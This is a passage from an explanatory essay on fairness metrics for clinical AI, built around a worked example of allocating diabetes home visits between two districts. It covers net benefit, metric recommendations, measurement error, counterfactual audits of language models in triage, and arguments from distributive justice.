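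A gap between groups can shrink because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Under the equal visits plan, the city could make detection equal by cancelling visits in A until the rate there also fell to 52.5%. Critics call this levelling down, because it closes the gap without helping anyone in B.

**Worst-group performance** avoids the problem by using only the lowest value, for example min(detection rate in A, detection rate in B). It is 52.5% for the equal visits plan, 60% for the equal detection plan and 51% for the most cases plan. Cancelling visits in A would not improve it. A related approach sets a minimum that every group must reach, such as a detection rate of 55%, and allows differences above it.

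Detection rates ignore how much disease each group has and whether finding it helps. **Subgroup net benefit**, which Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, takes both into account. For a group of N people, it is

1 − p + (λ/N) × [correct flags − (t/(1 − t)) × false alarms]

The first part, 1 − p, is the share of the group without the condition, so a group with more disease starts from a lower value. The rest is what the model adds. The letter λ stands for the share of harm the treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. The letter t is the risk at which action becomes worthwhile, and it determines how heavily a false alarm counts. If t is 20%, then t/(1 − t) is 0.25, and four false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

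Suppose treatment prevents half the harm of diabetes and t is 20%. Before any visits, the score is 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. The equal detection plan raises it to 0.9 + (0.5/10,000) × (600 − 150) = 0.9225 in A and 0.8 + (0.5/10,000) × (1,200 − 150) = 0.8525 in B. This shrinks the gap between the districts from 0.100 to 0.070. The gap would be 0.077 under the equal visits plan and 0.063 under the most cases plan.

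The most-cases plan therefore leaves the two districts closest in health, even though its detection rates are the furthest apart. An evaluator who wants to help the worst-off group would choose the equal-detection plan when comparing detection rates but the most-cases plan when comparing net benefit, because district B has more disease to begin with.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the metric on real data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their model predicted each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme. They set λ to 0.58, the reduction in risk reported for one such programme. The table gives the results per 10,000 people, and a result of 10,000 would mean that nobody in the group suffers from the disease.

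| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between the white and Asian groups narrowed by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version of the model that left out ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 points less benefit. The researchers also simulated referring 5% of people at random. This narrowed the gap by 25 points, but only because false alarms harmed both groups.

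When capacity is limited, helping the worst-off group may reduce the total benefit. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed scans for only 3% of people and varied how strongly the rules favoured the most deprived fifth of the population. The benefit to that fifth varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8, so giving priority to deprived people did little harm to the rest.

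The metric needs more assumptions than the others because someone has to choose λ and t, and different choices can change the result. If the right value of t is uncertain, an evaluator can plot the net benefit for each group over a range of values. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* does this for a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, with separate plots for patients with and without depression, diabetes or obesity.

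### Which metrics reviewers recommend

The metrics above are a small selection. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 metrics in 42 studies. Researchers had developed only 19 of them specifically for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures whether using the model leads to better decisions. All but two compare groups rather than individuals.

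To help evaluators choose, Matos and colleagues provide a decision tree with three questions:

1. Do the recorded outcomes reflect an acceptable state of affairs? If unequal access to care has distorted them, the tree leads to metrics that ignore outcomes, such as statistical parity. Otherwise it leads to metrics that compare performance.
2. Does the evaluation concern the risk scores or the decisions that follow from a threshold?
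3. Which kind of performance should be compared? For scores, the options are calibration, ranking and overall accuracy of the probabilities. For decisions, they are single measures such as the detection rate, summaries such as the percentage of correct decisions, and clinical usefulness.

They also judged each metric. Their main verdicts are as follows.

| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
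|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | If the legitimate factor is not expected to interact with the sensitive attribute |
| AUROC parity | Recommended | If reported with a calibration metric |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear clinical rationale; needs more testing |
| Statistical parity | Use with caution | Only if the groups have the same risk |
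| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report with false alarm rates |
| Equal predictive value | Use with caution | Report with the share of unflagged people who are free of the condition |
| Calibration by group | Use with caution | Show a plot for each group and add a measure of ranking |
| Worst-group detection rate | Use with caution | A single small group can distort it |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine two rates in one number |
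| Gap in overall accuracy | Inadvisable | Treats all errors as equally bad |

The diabetes example supports the last conclusion. In district A, the equal detection plan classifies 90% of residents correctly. A model that flagged nobody would also classify about 90% of them correctly, but it would find no cases.

Other parts of the advice fit public health less well. Matos and colleagues are wary of metrics that depend on a threshold, because analysts often choose the threshold arbitrarily. But the city's threshold follows from the number of visits it can give, which is 3,000. Detection rates at that threshold describe what will happen to residents, whereas AUROC averages over thresholds that the city will never use.

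The first question in the tree can also lead to an unsuitable metric. If the city distrusts its diabetes records, the tree leads to statistical parity, which Matos and colleagues recommend only where groups have the same risk, and here they do not. Conditional statistical parity would be a better choice, but the city would need good data on age, weight and family history in both districts. When outcome data are unreliable, it is often best to improve how they are collected.

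### Incomplete records

So far the example has assumed that the city knows about every case. In practice, it would probably test the model on past data first, by checking whether the people the model flags later received a diagnosis. Suppose the records are complete in A, but 400 of the 2,000 people with diabetes in B never saw a doctor and have no diagnosis.

The model flags 1,040 of the 1,600 recorded cases, so the measured detection rate in B is 65%. It flags only 160 of the 400 unrecorded cases, perhaps because people who avoid doctors leave little data for a model to use. The true detection rate is therefore (1,040 + 160)/2,000 = 60%. An evaluator would conclude that the model works better for B than for A, when it works equally well for both. The evaluator would also count 560 missed cases in B instead of 800.

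The missing diagnoses distort other metrics in the opposite direction. The 160 people whom the model correctly flagged but no doctor diagnosed count as false alarms. The measured predictive value in B falls from 67% to 58%, and the measured false alarm rate rises from 7.5% to 9.0%.

One remedy is to test a random sample of the people the model did not flag. B has 8,200 such people. According to the records, 6.8% of them have diabetes, but the true figure is 9.8%. If nurses tested 500 of them, they would find about 49 cases instead of the 34 expected from the records. These tests would use up visits, but without them the city could not know that its detection rate was wrong.

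### Small groups and confidence intervals

Even with complete records, a metric from a limited number of people is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a detection rate d based on n cases, the interval is roughly

d ± 1.96 × √[d(1 − d)/n]

The width of the interval depends on the number of cases, not the number of residents. The intervals below are all for a measured detection rate of 60% and use the Wilson method, a refinement of this formula that works better for small groups.

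| Cases in the group | Cases found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |

The difference between two groups' rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. If two groups have 50 cases each and the model finds 30 in both, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 percentage points in each direction. With so few cases, the evaluator can't tell whether the model treats the two groups equally, and it would be wrong to report that it does. The opposite mistake is common when someone compares many small groups and picks out the worst, whose result may be due to chance.

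Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics. When there is no simple formula for a metric's confidence interval, an evaluator can use bootstrapping. This means drawing hundreds of random samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputing the metric each time to see how much it varies.

Confidence intervals do not correct for bad records. In district B, the interval around the measured rate of 65% runs from about 63% to 67%, which excludes the true rate of 60%. More records with the same flaws would narrow the interval and make the wrong rate look more certain.

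### Comparing individuals, and changing who the patient is

A model can score well on group metrics while treating individuals inconsistently. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions, so the difference between two people's scores should be no greater than the difference between the people themselves. Measuring how similar two people are is difficult, and Gao and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do it in health.

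A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Checking this for a resident of district A means estimating what their weight, income and medical history would have been in district B, which requires a detailed theory of how the district affects health. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the model is not a substitute for this check, because other data can reveal the attribute. Matos and colleagues cite a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery. The gap between the shares of men and women it flagged was 13.4 percentage points when the developers left out sensitive attributes, and 3.8 points when they included them.

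Large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, allow a simpler version of the counterfactual test. The evaluator takes a written case, changes only the words that describe the patient's group, and checks whether the answer changes. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, applied this test to ten models that assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. Their procedure would suit other uses too:

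1. Run each case without any social information to get a baseline.
2. Add one phrase, such as a statement that the family needs an interpreter, and leave all the clinical details alone.
3. Run identical cases several times, to make sure that changes are not random. One model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so the researchers excluded it.
4. Record the direction of each change, since treating a child as less urgent is usually more dangerous than the reverse.
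5. Add a clinical fact that should change the answer, such as a seizure. A model that ignores everything would otherwise pass the test.

A small model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its answer after 5.3% of the additions, compared with 16.0% before this training. A much larger medical model changed its answer after 41.2%. The further-trained small model still responded to new information, raising the urgency in every case when the researchers added a seizure.

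The test also needs a neutral comparison. Before the extra training, the small model changed its answer in 26% of cases when a phrase was added saying that the patient needed an interpreter, and in 19% when the phrase said that the patient spoke English. Much of the change therefore came from adding any phrase at all. The direction of the change was more informative. The model raised the urgency in 17% of cases with the interpreter phrase, compared with 5% with the English phrase.

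In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested five models on 120 real emergency cases, each presented in several versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Working alone, the models assigned a different urgency to the Black and white versions of a case in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. When the ratings differed, the models usually rated the Black patient as more urgent.

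The researchers then had five copies of each model discuss the case as a team and give a joint answer. They tried four ways of organising the discussion, which made 20 combinations of model and team. In all 20, the average gap was still in the same direction. It was small, at most 0.07 of an urgency level, but neither instructing the models to be fair nor removing racial words before the final step changed it by more than about 0.02.

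This difference is visible only when someone compares the answers for the Black and white versions side by side. An audit that compared accuracy would have missed it, because the models were about equally accurate for both versions when measured against the urgency levels in the hospital's records. Reading the answers one at a time would also have missed it, because each looked medically reasonable. Wang and colleagues also had two of the models explain their reasons, and none of the 1,983 explanations from cases where the two versions ended up with different urgency levels mentioned race.

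When the researchers removed every mention of race from the description they gave each copy of the model, the gap necessarily disappeared and accuracy hardly changed. Other details in the description, such as a name, a language or an address, can still reveal race.

Wang and colleagues drew their cases from a single emergency department source and gave no confidence intervals for the gaps, so the consistent direction of the gaps is stronger evidence than the size of any one. Results for one decision also may not hold for another. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports that the medical assistant OpenEvidence gave consistent advice on triage, tests and treatment across 20 descriptions of patients, but its advice on mental health screening differed sharply.

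A health department that uses a language model to sort requests for home visits could run the same kind of test by changing the district or the language in each request. The test would show whether the model reacts to those changes, but not whether people in district B write shorter requests, describe their symptoms differently or never ask for a visit, because it holds all of that constant.

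## Why the numbers need ethical and qualitative work, and the reverse

Each of the city's three plans for home visits is fair by some measure, and more computing would not have changed that. The argument that evaluators need something besides metrics starts from cases like this one. It has four premises:

1. Fairness metrics can conflict.
2. No calculation determines which metric should give way.
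3. Every metric takes its groups, label and threshold as given.
4. Some wrongs, such as stigma, surveillance without consent or exclusion from the decision, leave no trace in error rates.

If all four premises are true, metrics alone cannot settle whether a system is fair. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) concludes that evaluators must combine quantitative and qualitative assessment with a review by stakeholders, meaning anyone affected by the system or responsible for it. An editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* takes a similar view, urging hospitals to address biased training data and the settings in which they use AI, according to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026). The case still depends on the premises, because an editorial states a position without proving it.

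The premise that fairness metrics can conflict follows from arithmetic, at least when prevalence differs between groups and the model makes mistakes. The other premises are open to serious objections.

### Whether a calculation can choose

Some researchers treat fairness as an optimisation problem. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) judge a decision rule by how well it achieves the decision maker's goal and by how fair it is. They look for the Pareto frontier, the set of rules for which no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A decision maker can discard every other rule, because some alternative does better on one measure and no worse on the other.

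The city can do this with its three plans, taking the number of cases found as its goal.

| Measure of unfairness | Equal visits (1,725 found) | Equal detection (1,800 found) | Most cases (1,845 found) | Plans on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share of residents visited | 0 points | 6 points | 12 points | All three |
| Gap in detection rate | 15 points | 0 points | 16 points | Equal detection and most cases |
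| Gap in net benefit | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.063 | Most cases only |

If the city cares about detection rates, it can drop the equal visits plan, which finds fewer cases than the equal detection plan and leaves a wider gap. But the measure of unfairness determines which plans remain and whether there is a trade-off at all. Wilms and Heitz accept that someone has to choose the measure, and that this makes algorithmic fairness a philosophical as well as a mathematical problem.

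An optimiser can also satisfy a metric in ways that few people would call fair. Wilms and Heitz show that, for some metrics, the best rule may favour people less likely to have the outcome over people more likely to have it. The city could close the gap in predictive value this way by sending nurses to low-risk residents of district B instead of high-risk ones, until the nurses found cases on fewer of their visits there.

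Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, goes further and rejects the idea that optimising a decision can make it just. He objects that the usual method examines only the decision and ignores what led to it and what follows from it. His main example is the use of risk scores in American courts, the subject of the COMPAS dispute. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy both sides' fairness metrics. But Green argues that discrimination has created conditions in which Black people are at higher risk of committing crimes. Courts that relied on the tool would therefore still jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants before trial, and the metrics would make this look fair.

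Green wants reformers to reduce the inequality that exists before the decision and the harm that follows it. For the city, this could mean tackling the causes of diabetes in B and opening walk-in testing so that people the model misses can still get tested. Neither option appears in the table, because the 3,000 visits are fixed in all three plans.

His argument applies only partly to public health, because a flag in the city leads to a visit from a nurse, while a flag in court can lead to jail. With a perfect diabetes model, nurses would make 1,000 visits to A and 2,000 to B and find every case, which is hardly unfair to B. His argument is much stronger when people want to avoid being flagged, for instance if a health department uses a model to decide which families to report to child protection.

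### When the law or a mandate has already chosen

Sometimes the law or a health agency's mandate already fixes the metric, leaving the evaluator no choice to make. If an elected council has told the health department to find as many cases as possible, the department should use the plan that finds the most. An evaluator who prefers equal detection can say so, but has no authority to replace the council's aim.

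The law is often less specific. Wilms and Heitz mention a legal obligation to search for less discriminatory alternatives. A decision maker must then compare options, but the comparison still needs a metric.

A precise rule may not suit the decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the "four-fifths rule" as an example of a fixed threshold. The rule comes from American employment guidelines and treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. If the city used this rule, the equal detection plan would fail, because the 12% of residents visited in A is two-thirds of the 18% visited in B. The equal visits plan would pass, although it misses 950 people with diabetes in B.

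Requirements also change. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) considers how his advice to hospital leaders holds up as the US government narrows its requirements. In the UK, the NHS Race and Health Observatory wants broader requirements, as Bone (2026) reports in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*. When requirements change, a system can start or stop complying without treating anyone differently.

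### What every metric takes as given

An evaluator has to choose the groups, the label and the threshold before computing anything. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports experiments in which conclusions about fairness varied with the metric, the threshold and the definition of the groups.

The same paper proposes another calculation, the Fairness Disagreement Index, which measures how inconsistent the metrics are. The index can show that a conclusion about fairness depends on the choice of metric, but not which metric to trust or whether all of them leave out the same people.

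Mobile clinics in South Africa use AI to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (Rennie Naidoo, Wits University, 2026) reports that one programme had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 clinics by December 2024. It warns that an apparently objective assessment of health need may instead reflect who can reach a clinic.

An evaluator might find equal detection rates across groups among the people the programme screened. Those rates exclude people who never reached a clinic and so have no X-ray, and no metric shows why they stayed away. The reason might be distance, the loss of a day's pay or fear that neighbours would see them, and each needs a different remedy.

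Critics rightly object that qualitative work is subjective and hard to repeat. Two interviewers can bring back different accounts from the same district, while two analysts who apply the same formula to the same data get the same number. But the analysts agree only because someone has already chosen the formula and the data, and that choice may be no more systematic than the interviews. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that researchers and evaluators often have to decide which fairness concerns to measure first, and that they do so ad hoc.

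Written reasons help with both problems. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls for evaluators to record each indicator and why they selected it. Readers can then check whether a reason depends on a false belief about the district, or whether the evaluator reasoned differently in a similar case, even though they can't recompute the reason.

### Wrongs that error rates miss

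Suppose the city had trained its diabetes model on residents' supermarket purchases without telling them. The detection rates would be the same if the residents had agreed, or if neighbours learned to recognise the nurses' van and began to gossip about who was ill.

Chakradeo and colleagues describe a real case of patients being excluded from the decision. Doctors in many countries use scores to track how active Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis are in children, but clinician researchers developed these scores without involving patients. Fatigue is a priority for patients and is common even when their disease counts as mild, but clinicians often ignore it. Such a score could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still leave out something that matters to patients in all of them.

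Evaluators can uncover some hidden wrongs by measuring more. A survey can count the people who feel stigmatised, and better metrics can detect unequal treatment that simpler ones miss. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and the groups' results look equal. To detect this, he and his co-authors calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then train a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

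This reply is partly right, because what counts as invisible depends on the metrics available. But Ferrara's test examines how a model arrives at its scores and can't show whether anyone consented to the use of their data. Researchers often have to talk to people before they can write good survey questions about stigma. Even a precise result, such as 8% of visited residents feeling ashamed, would not settle whether the programme should continue.

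Choosing between metrics requires ethical analysis, so showing that two metrics conflict does not by itself establish a need for interviews. Interviews could show that most residents prefer equal detection to 45 extra diagnoses, but a majority can prefer something unjust. If evaluators doubt the label or suspect harms that nobody has recorded, they mainly need qualitative research.

### What only numbers can show

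Ethical and qualitative work also needs numbers. Researchers cannot use interviews and moral arguments to measure a gap, find a disparity nobody has noticed, or check whether a repair worked.

Under the equal visits plan, the nurses miss 950 people with diabetes in B. None of these people knows they have it, so none can tell an interviewer. The nurses' experience would also be misleading. They would find diabetes on 70% of their visits in B and 45% in A, and might well conclude that the model works better for B, although it misses a larger share of the cases there. They see the predictive value in their daily work but not the missed cases, because they visit only the people on their list.

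Problems in real systems can also go unnoticed. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* notes that clinicians and other users are often unaware of biases in how algorithms detect disease. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* cites a study in which AI models identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which their developers had neither programmed nor expected. It also cites analyses in which finer racial categories revealed underdiagnosis of particular communities that broad categories had hidden.

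Fixes to an algorithm also need to be measured. Ethical reasoning could show that spending was the wrong thing to predict in the care management algorithm that Obermeyer and his co-authors studied, but finding out how much of the bias the new version removed required counting chronic conditions.

Numbers can also fail at these tasks. According to Ferrara, the usual practice of comparing one figure with a fixed threshold can mistake noise in small groups for bias and miss significant disparities in large ones. His thesis proposes a statistical test that adapts to the size of each group and identifies groups too small to detect unfairness in. Interviews may be the best evidence available for those groups. They may also be the best starting point for disabled people, since Vogt's *Disability and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* found little research on how health AI affects them.

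Supporters of metrics also make a good argument that an agency that sets a numerical target commits itself to something others can check. If the city promises to detect 60% of cases in each district, a residents' group can ask for the results a year later. It is harder to show that the city has broken a promise to listen to communities. Green quotes researchers who believe that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles".

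ProPublica used error rates to challenge the COMPAS recidivism tool, but the developer could answer with a different metric. A fairness target is a much firmer commitment if an agency publishes it before it knows the results.

### Delay and false reassurance

Qualitative work takes time, and delay can do harm. Suppose the city spreads its 3,000 visits evenly over a year under the equal detection plan. It would find 150 cases a month. Three months of interviews before the first visit would postpone 450 diagnoses, 300 of them in B, the district with more disease.

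Staff time is also short. TechTarget's *Overcoming struggles to define algorithmic fairness in healthcare* reports concern that fairness work will add work for overburdened clinicians. In the same article, John Banja, a medical ethicist at Emory University, says many health systems are already taking a "wait and see" approach to AI because they lack resources or are wary of its pitfalls.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the agency can undo its mistakes. The city could start the visits, interview residents during the first weeks and then move visits from one district to the other. A health department that plans to give police the names of people at risk of an overdose could not take the names back, so it should do the qualitative work first.

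A more troubling objection is that consultation can make a system look respectable when the agency ought to stop it. *Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, describes human oversight of health AI as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the system's output properly. A focus group could easily provide the same symbolic reassurance.

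Metrics can also make a questionable practice look legitimate, so dropping the interviews would not solve the problem. Green argues, for example, that using risk scores in court makes it seem legitimate to jail people because of crimes they might commit. An agency can reduce the problem by writing down in advance which findings, from metrics or fieldwork, would lead it to stop using the system. An agency that can't name any such findings is probably evaluating the system for show.

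### Always both, or only in some cases

The strong claim is that every evaluation needs both qualitative and quantitative methods, and a weaker one is that an evaluation needs both only when definitions of fairness conflict or the label is in doubt.

Either quantitative or qualitative work can sometimes show unfairness without the other. Everyone wants a correct reading from a pulse oximeter, and a blood test can check it. An evaluator who finds that the device is less accurate on darker skin doesn't need a focus group to call this unfair. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites pulse oximetry among its reasons for treating validation in subgroups as essential. Similarly, people don't need a detection rate to object to a department that secretly passes patients' names to the police.

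A defender of the strong thesis could answer, correctly, that someone had to think about the oximeter before deciding that its label was sound. But this answer weakens the thesis to the claim that someone must always think about the label, which might take an hour instead of three months.

The weaker thesis is slightly too narrow. If the city had secretly used supermarket data, residents would have reason to complain even if all the metrics gave the same result and the label was sound. The thesis should add that an evaluator also needs both approaches when the system could harm the people it flags or uses their data without their knowledge.

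The difference matters most to an evaluator with little time. Under the strong thesis, one person responsible for ten systems would have to do fieldwork on all ten, and most of it would be too shallow to find much. Under the amended weaker thesis, the same person could spend about a day on each system, answering three questions:

- Do the plausible metrics favour the same option?
- Could access to care or earlier treatment have distorted the label?
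- Could a flag harm someone, or does the system use data that people don't know about?

Phoning someone who works with the system and someone it affects would help with the last two. If nothing turns up, the evaluator can publish the metrics with the reasons for choosing them. If something does, the evaluator can focus the fieldwork or ethical analysis on it.

The diabetes programme needs both approaches under either thesis. Different plans score best on different metrics, and 400 people with diabetes in B have no recorded diagnosis. Interviews could explore why people in B avoid doctors. It is a question of justice whether 45 more diagnoses justify a lower detection rate in A.

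## Reasoning from principles of justice to a fairness notion

Nobody can compute whether 45 more diagnoses justify a lower detection rate in district A, but an evaluator can still reason about it in an orderly way. Ethical analysis has five steps:

1. State what claims people have on the benefit, and on what grounds.
2. List the principles of justice that bear on those claims.
3. Work out what each principle implies for the decision.
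4. Test the implications on cases, real or invented, where the right answer seems clear.
5. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, revise one of them, and repeat until they fit.

Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls. It is not a proof, so two careful evaluators can reach different views, but each should be able to identify the step where they began to disagree.

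### Who has a claim on a visit

Every fairness metric includes an assumption about who has a claim to a benefit. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "claim differentiator" for a feature that justifies giving some people more than others, such as need or merit. Statistical parity has no such feature, so everyone in the city has an equal claim to a visit. Under equal opportunity, only people with diabetes have a claim.

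Illness is the obvious basis for a claim to a visit in the diabetes programme, since a visit does little for a healthy resident. If claims depend on illness, treating equal claims equally leads to the equal detection plan. But before they visit, the nurses know only each person's predicted risk, and someone could argue that claims depend on that risk instead, so that two people with a 40% risk have equal claims wherever they live. In that case the city should visit people in order of their scores regardless of district, which is the most cases plan if the scores are well calibrated.

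People without diabetes have a claim of their own, which is not to be troubled without good reason. This claim is weak when a nurse offers a free test, but much stronger when an agency can compel people to do something.

### Five principles and the plans they favour

| Principle | Meaning | Metric it supports | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | People with equal claims should get the same | Gap in share visited, detection rate or net benefit | Any of the three, depending on the metric |
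| Priority to the worse off | A benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it | Weighted sum of net benefit, or net benefit of the worst-off group | Most cases, or even more visits to B |
| Sufficiency | Everyone should have enough, and inequality above that level matters less or not at all | A minimum for every group, such as a detection rate of 55% | Equal detection |
| Greatest total benefit | The sum of benefits should be as large as possible | Total cases found, or total net benefit | Most cases |
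| Distribution by need | Help should go to people according to how much they need it | Detection rate, or visits per case | Equal detection, or a split of 1,000 and 2,000 |

Equality is the least specific of these principles. It supports the equal visits plan if evaluators compare the service provided, the equal detection plan if they compare ill people's chances of detection, and the most cases plan if they compare the districts' health. An evaluator who writes only that the system should treat both districts equally has not yet specified what should be equal.

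Priority to the worse off can take the form of a weighted sum. In the version that Baumann and colleagues give, the best option is the one that maximises

k × (average benefit in the worse-off group) + (average benefit in the better-off group)

where k is greater than 1. As k grows, the rule approaches maximin, which considers only the worst-off group and which Rawls defended in a form he called the difference principle. If B is the worse-off district, even a small extra weight takes the city past the most cases plan. At that plan, moving another visit from A to B would lose about as many cases as it gained, so counting cases in B for more would tip the balance towards B.

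B has more diabetes, but it may not be worse off in the relevant sense, because a person with undiagnosed diabetes in A may be just as ill as one in B. The formula compares group averages, whereas many philosophers who defend giving priority to the worse off care about individuals. To justify finding a case in B before one in A, the evaluator needs a further reason, such as that people in B are poorer and have fewer clinics, so the disease harms them more.

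Which plans satisfy sufficiency depends on where the minimum is set. With a minimum detection rate of 55%, only the equal detection plan passes. With a minimum of 50%, all three plans pass, so the principle no longer helps to choose between them.

Need can also be interpreted in more than one way. If people with the same need should have the same chance of help, the detection rates should be equal. If services should be proportional to need, B should get twice as many visits as A because it has twice as many cases, or 2,000 visits to A's 1,000. None of the three plans allocates visits this way.

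Total benefit, priority and some versions of equality all support the most-cases plan. When principles converge like this, people who disagree about justice can still agree on what to do. But their principles may later support different plans, for example if A turned out to be the poorer district.

### Testing a principle on cases

Suppose the evaluator leans towards equal detection, on the principle that everyone with diabetes should have the same chance of being found. The evaluator can test this judgement by changing a fact and seeing whether the judgement changes.

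The evaluator might first imagine that A is poor and B is rich. If taking visits from A to gain 45 diagnoses seemed acceptable before but now seems wrong, then the evaluator's judgment depended on poverty, and the principle should include it.

Suppose the area also includes a district of scattered farms, where one visit takes a nurse the whole day. Equal detection there would use up much of the nurses' time and leave many more people undiagnosed elsewhere, but maximising the total number of cases found could mean that no nurse ever goes to the farms. Both outcomes are hard to accept, so the evaluator might revise the principle to give everyone with diabetes a reasonable chance of being found and, beyond that point, send nurses where they will find the most cases.

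If 55% counts as a reasonable chance, the revised principle leads to a fourth plan for the original city, with about 1,030 visits in A and 1,970 in B. If the yield changes evenly between the plans already calculated, nurses would find about 1,825 cases, which is 25 more than under equal detection and 20 fewer than under the plan that finds the most cases.

The evaluator could instead have kept the original principle and accepted its consequences. The method does not determine whether to give up the principle or the judgement that conflicts with it. A judgement that holds across many variations of a case deserves more trust than a reaction to a single strange one.

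### The levelling-down objection

Cancelling visits in A just to close the gap with B would be levelling down. The levelling-down objection to equality is that, taken alone, it counts this as an improvement. In an extreme example, a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, and the equal outcome would be to let all three drown.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness software can close a gap between groups by making one worse off without helping the other. In the paper's example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers move some Black patients about whom the system is unsure from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap in detection remains when further false alarms become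 unacceptable, the developers could close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This doesn't help Black patients, and some white patients lose the follow-up that would have caught their cancer.

Parity requires equal rates across groups but doesn't set how high those rates should be. Detection rates of 80% in both groups satisfy it, as do rates of 40%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies parity. The way to reach parity with the least loss of accuracy is to change the model's least certain predictions, in one direction for one group and in the opposite direction for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap shrank partly because results for the better-off group got worse. Some of that loss may have been necessary to help the other group. But fairness reports tend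 to give only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which group's results got worse, or why.

The doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

Most egalitarians do not have to accept levelling down, because they are pluralists who value equality alongside other goods such as welfare. They can say that drowning all three passengers would be better in one respect but far worse overall. A developer who optimises for parity alone, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call "strict egalitarianism by default", cannot make this argument.

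Levelling down can also be defended as a way to put pressure on developers. If a hospital refuses to use a tool for anyone until it works for everyone, the developer has a reason to fix it. That may justify a short delay, but the delay harms patients whose cancers the tool would have caught.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "minimum rate constraints", under which developers set a minimum rate for every group and improve the system for any group below it. This expresses the principle of sufficiency as a metric. It avoids pointless harm, but someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to reach the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective point at which to stop.

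The levelling-down objection has less force in the city because visits are scarce. When the city moves 300 visits from A to B, people in B gain visits that people in A lose, so this redistributes visits rather than levelling down.

When visits are scarce, requiring a minimum detection rate also comes closer to requiring parity. Finding 70% of cases in both districts would mean finding 2,100 people, more than the city can find with 3,000 visits. The highest minimum both districts can reach is 60%, and only the equal detection plan reaches it. Choosing a minimum rather than parity therefore makes a difference only if the city sets the minimum below 60%.

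### Whether unequal error rates are unfair at all

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself. He imagines giving each person a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labeled chance as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

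In the first room, 12 people have coins marked 75% and 8 have coins marked 12.5%. In the second, 10 people have coins marked 60% and 10 have coins marked 40%. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as marked.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Detection rate | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
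| False alarm rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
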